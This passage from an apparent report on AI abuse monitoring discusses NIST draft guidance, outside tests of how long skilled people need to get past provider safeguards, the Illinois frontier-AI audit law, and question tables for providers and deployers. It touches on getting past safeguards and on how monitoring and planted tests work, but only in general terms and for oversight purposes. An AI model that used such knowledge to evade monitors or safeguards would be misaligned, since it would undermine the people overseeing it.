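NIST's draft is weakest where abuse monitoring differs most from ordinary security. NIST gives the lowest of three priorities to combining evidence from several sources to protect AI systems, and says only that standard practices apply. But finding one attacker behind 40 accounts depends on combining such evidence. NIST gives top priority to monitoring external AI providers but adds no AI-specific advice. A deployer may need to know when a provider's filter has sent a request to a weaker model, a problem most other suppliers don't create. These priorities may change, because in April NIST was considering several options, including removing them.

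These documents are useful for finding controls that a team has forgotten. None of them can show that a company's monitoring works, because a team can log everything and still miss most abuse. A customer who hears that a product is "aligned with NIST" should ask which document, version and items the supplier means.

The catalogues can also supply ideas for planted tests. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, focused on agents and open for comment until 18 December. Guidance on responding to incidents is less developed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that covers misuse as well as attacks on AI systems, but it lists an update to NIST's incident response guidelines as future work.

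### Independent review

Published evaluations by outside testers are the best public evidence about providers' safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tested how long skilled people needed to get past them. But these tests mainly measure whether an attacker can get a harmful answer. They provide much less evidence about whether the provider would notice the attacker's accounts over the following weeks, or treat a wrongly banned customer fairly.

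A useful evaluation states the date, the model version, how many hours the testers spent and what access they had. It also states who paid for the work and whether the provider could hold back any findings. If the provider has since changed its model or classifiers, the results may no longer apply.

One participant in CAISI's workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. Illinois has responded by requiring outside audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which generally rely on developers' own disclosures.

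Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later. The law applies to frontier-model developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

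Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of a frontier model's risks and the developer's measures against them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days.

The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That will be difficult for abuse monitoring, where Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards. NIST (2026) also lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question. Early auditors may therefore check mainly whether a developer did what it promised, which is easier than deciding whether the promises were good enough. The developer also hires the auditor, who will probably want to be hired again the next year.

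Even so, an auditor with access to internal records could check things that no customer can, such as how many planted cases a provider missed. The first required audits are not due until at least 2028, and most deployers will never need one under this law. A deployer can arrange a modest review by asking a security company, or a colleague from another department, to write and run the planted tests.

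### Questions to ask

For a provider:

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which of our requests do you monitor? | The share for each product and cloud platform, and what changes under zero data retention |
| How much planted abuse do you detect, and how quickly? | The number of cases, who chose them, how many the provider missed, and times that start at the first abusive request |
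| Who outside the company has tested your safeguards? | The tester's name, the date, the model version, and at least one weakness the tester found |
| What happens if one of our users breaks your rules? | The warning we would get, how long we would have to act, and a way to block that user alone |
| How many honest customers do you restrict by mistake? | An estimate from a random sample, and an appeal to somebody who didn't make the original decision |

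For one's own team:

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| What is the worst thing our model could do if someone manipulated it today? | A specific action, the limit in code that contains it, and the date somebody last tested that limit |
| Which planted case did we miss most recently? | A real example, its cause, and the result of the repeat test; a team that has never missed one probably needs harder cases |
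| Who would cancel a stolen key at two on a Sunday morning? | A name, a deputy, and the time it took in the last drill |
| Which uses of AI do we not monitor? | A list with reasons, including what the team suspects but can't measure |
| How many honest customers did we block last month? | A figure for each product and language, and what the team changed as a result |
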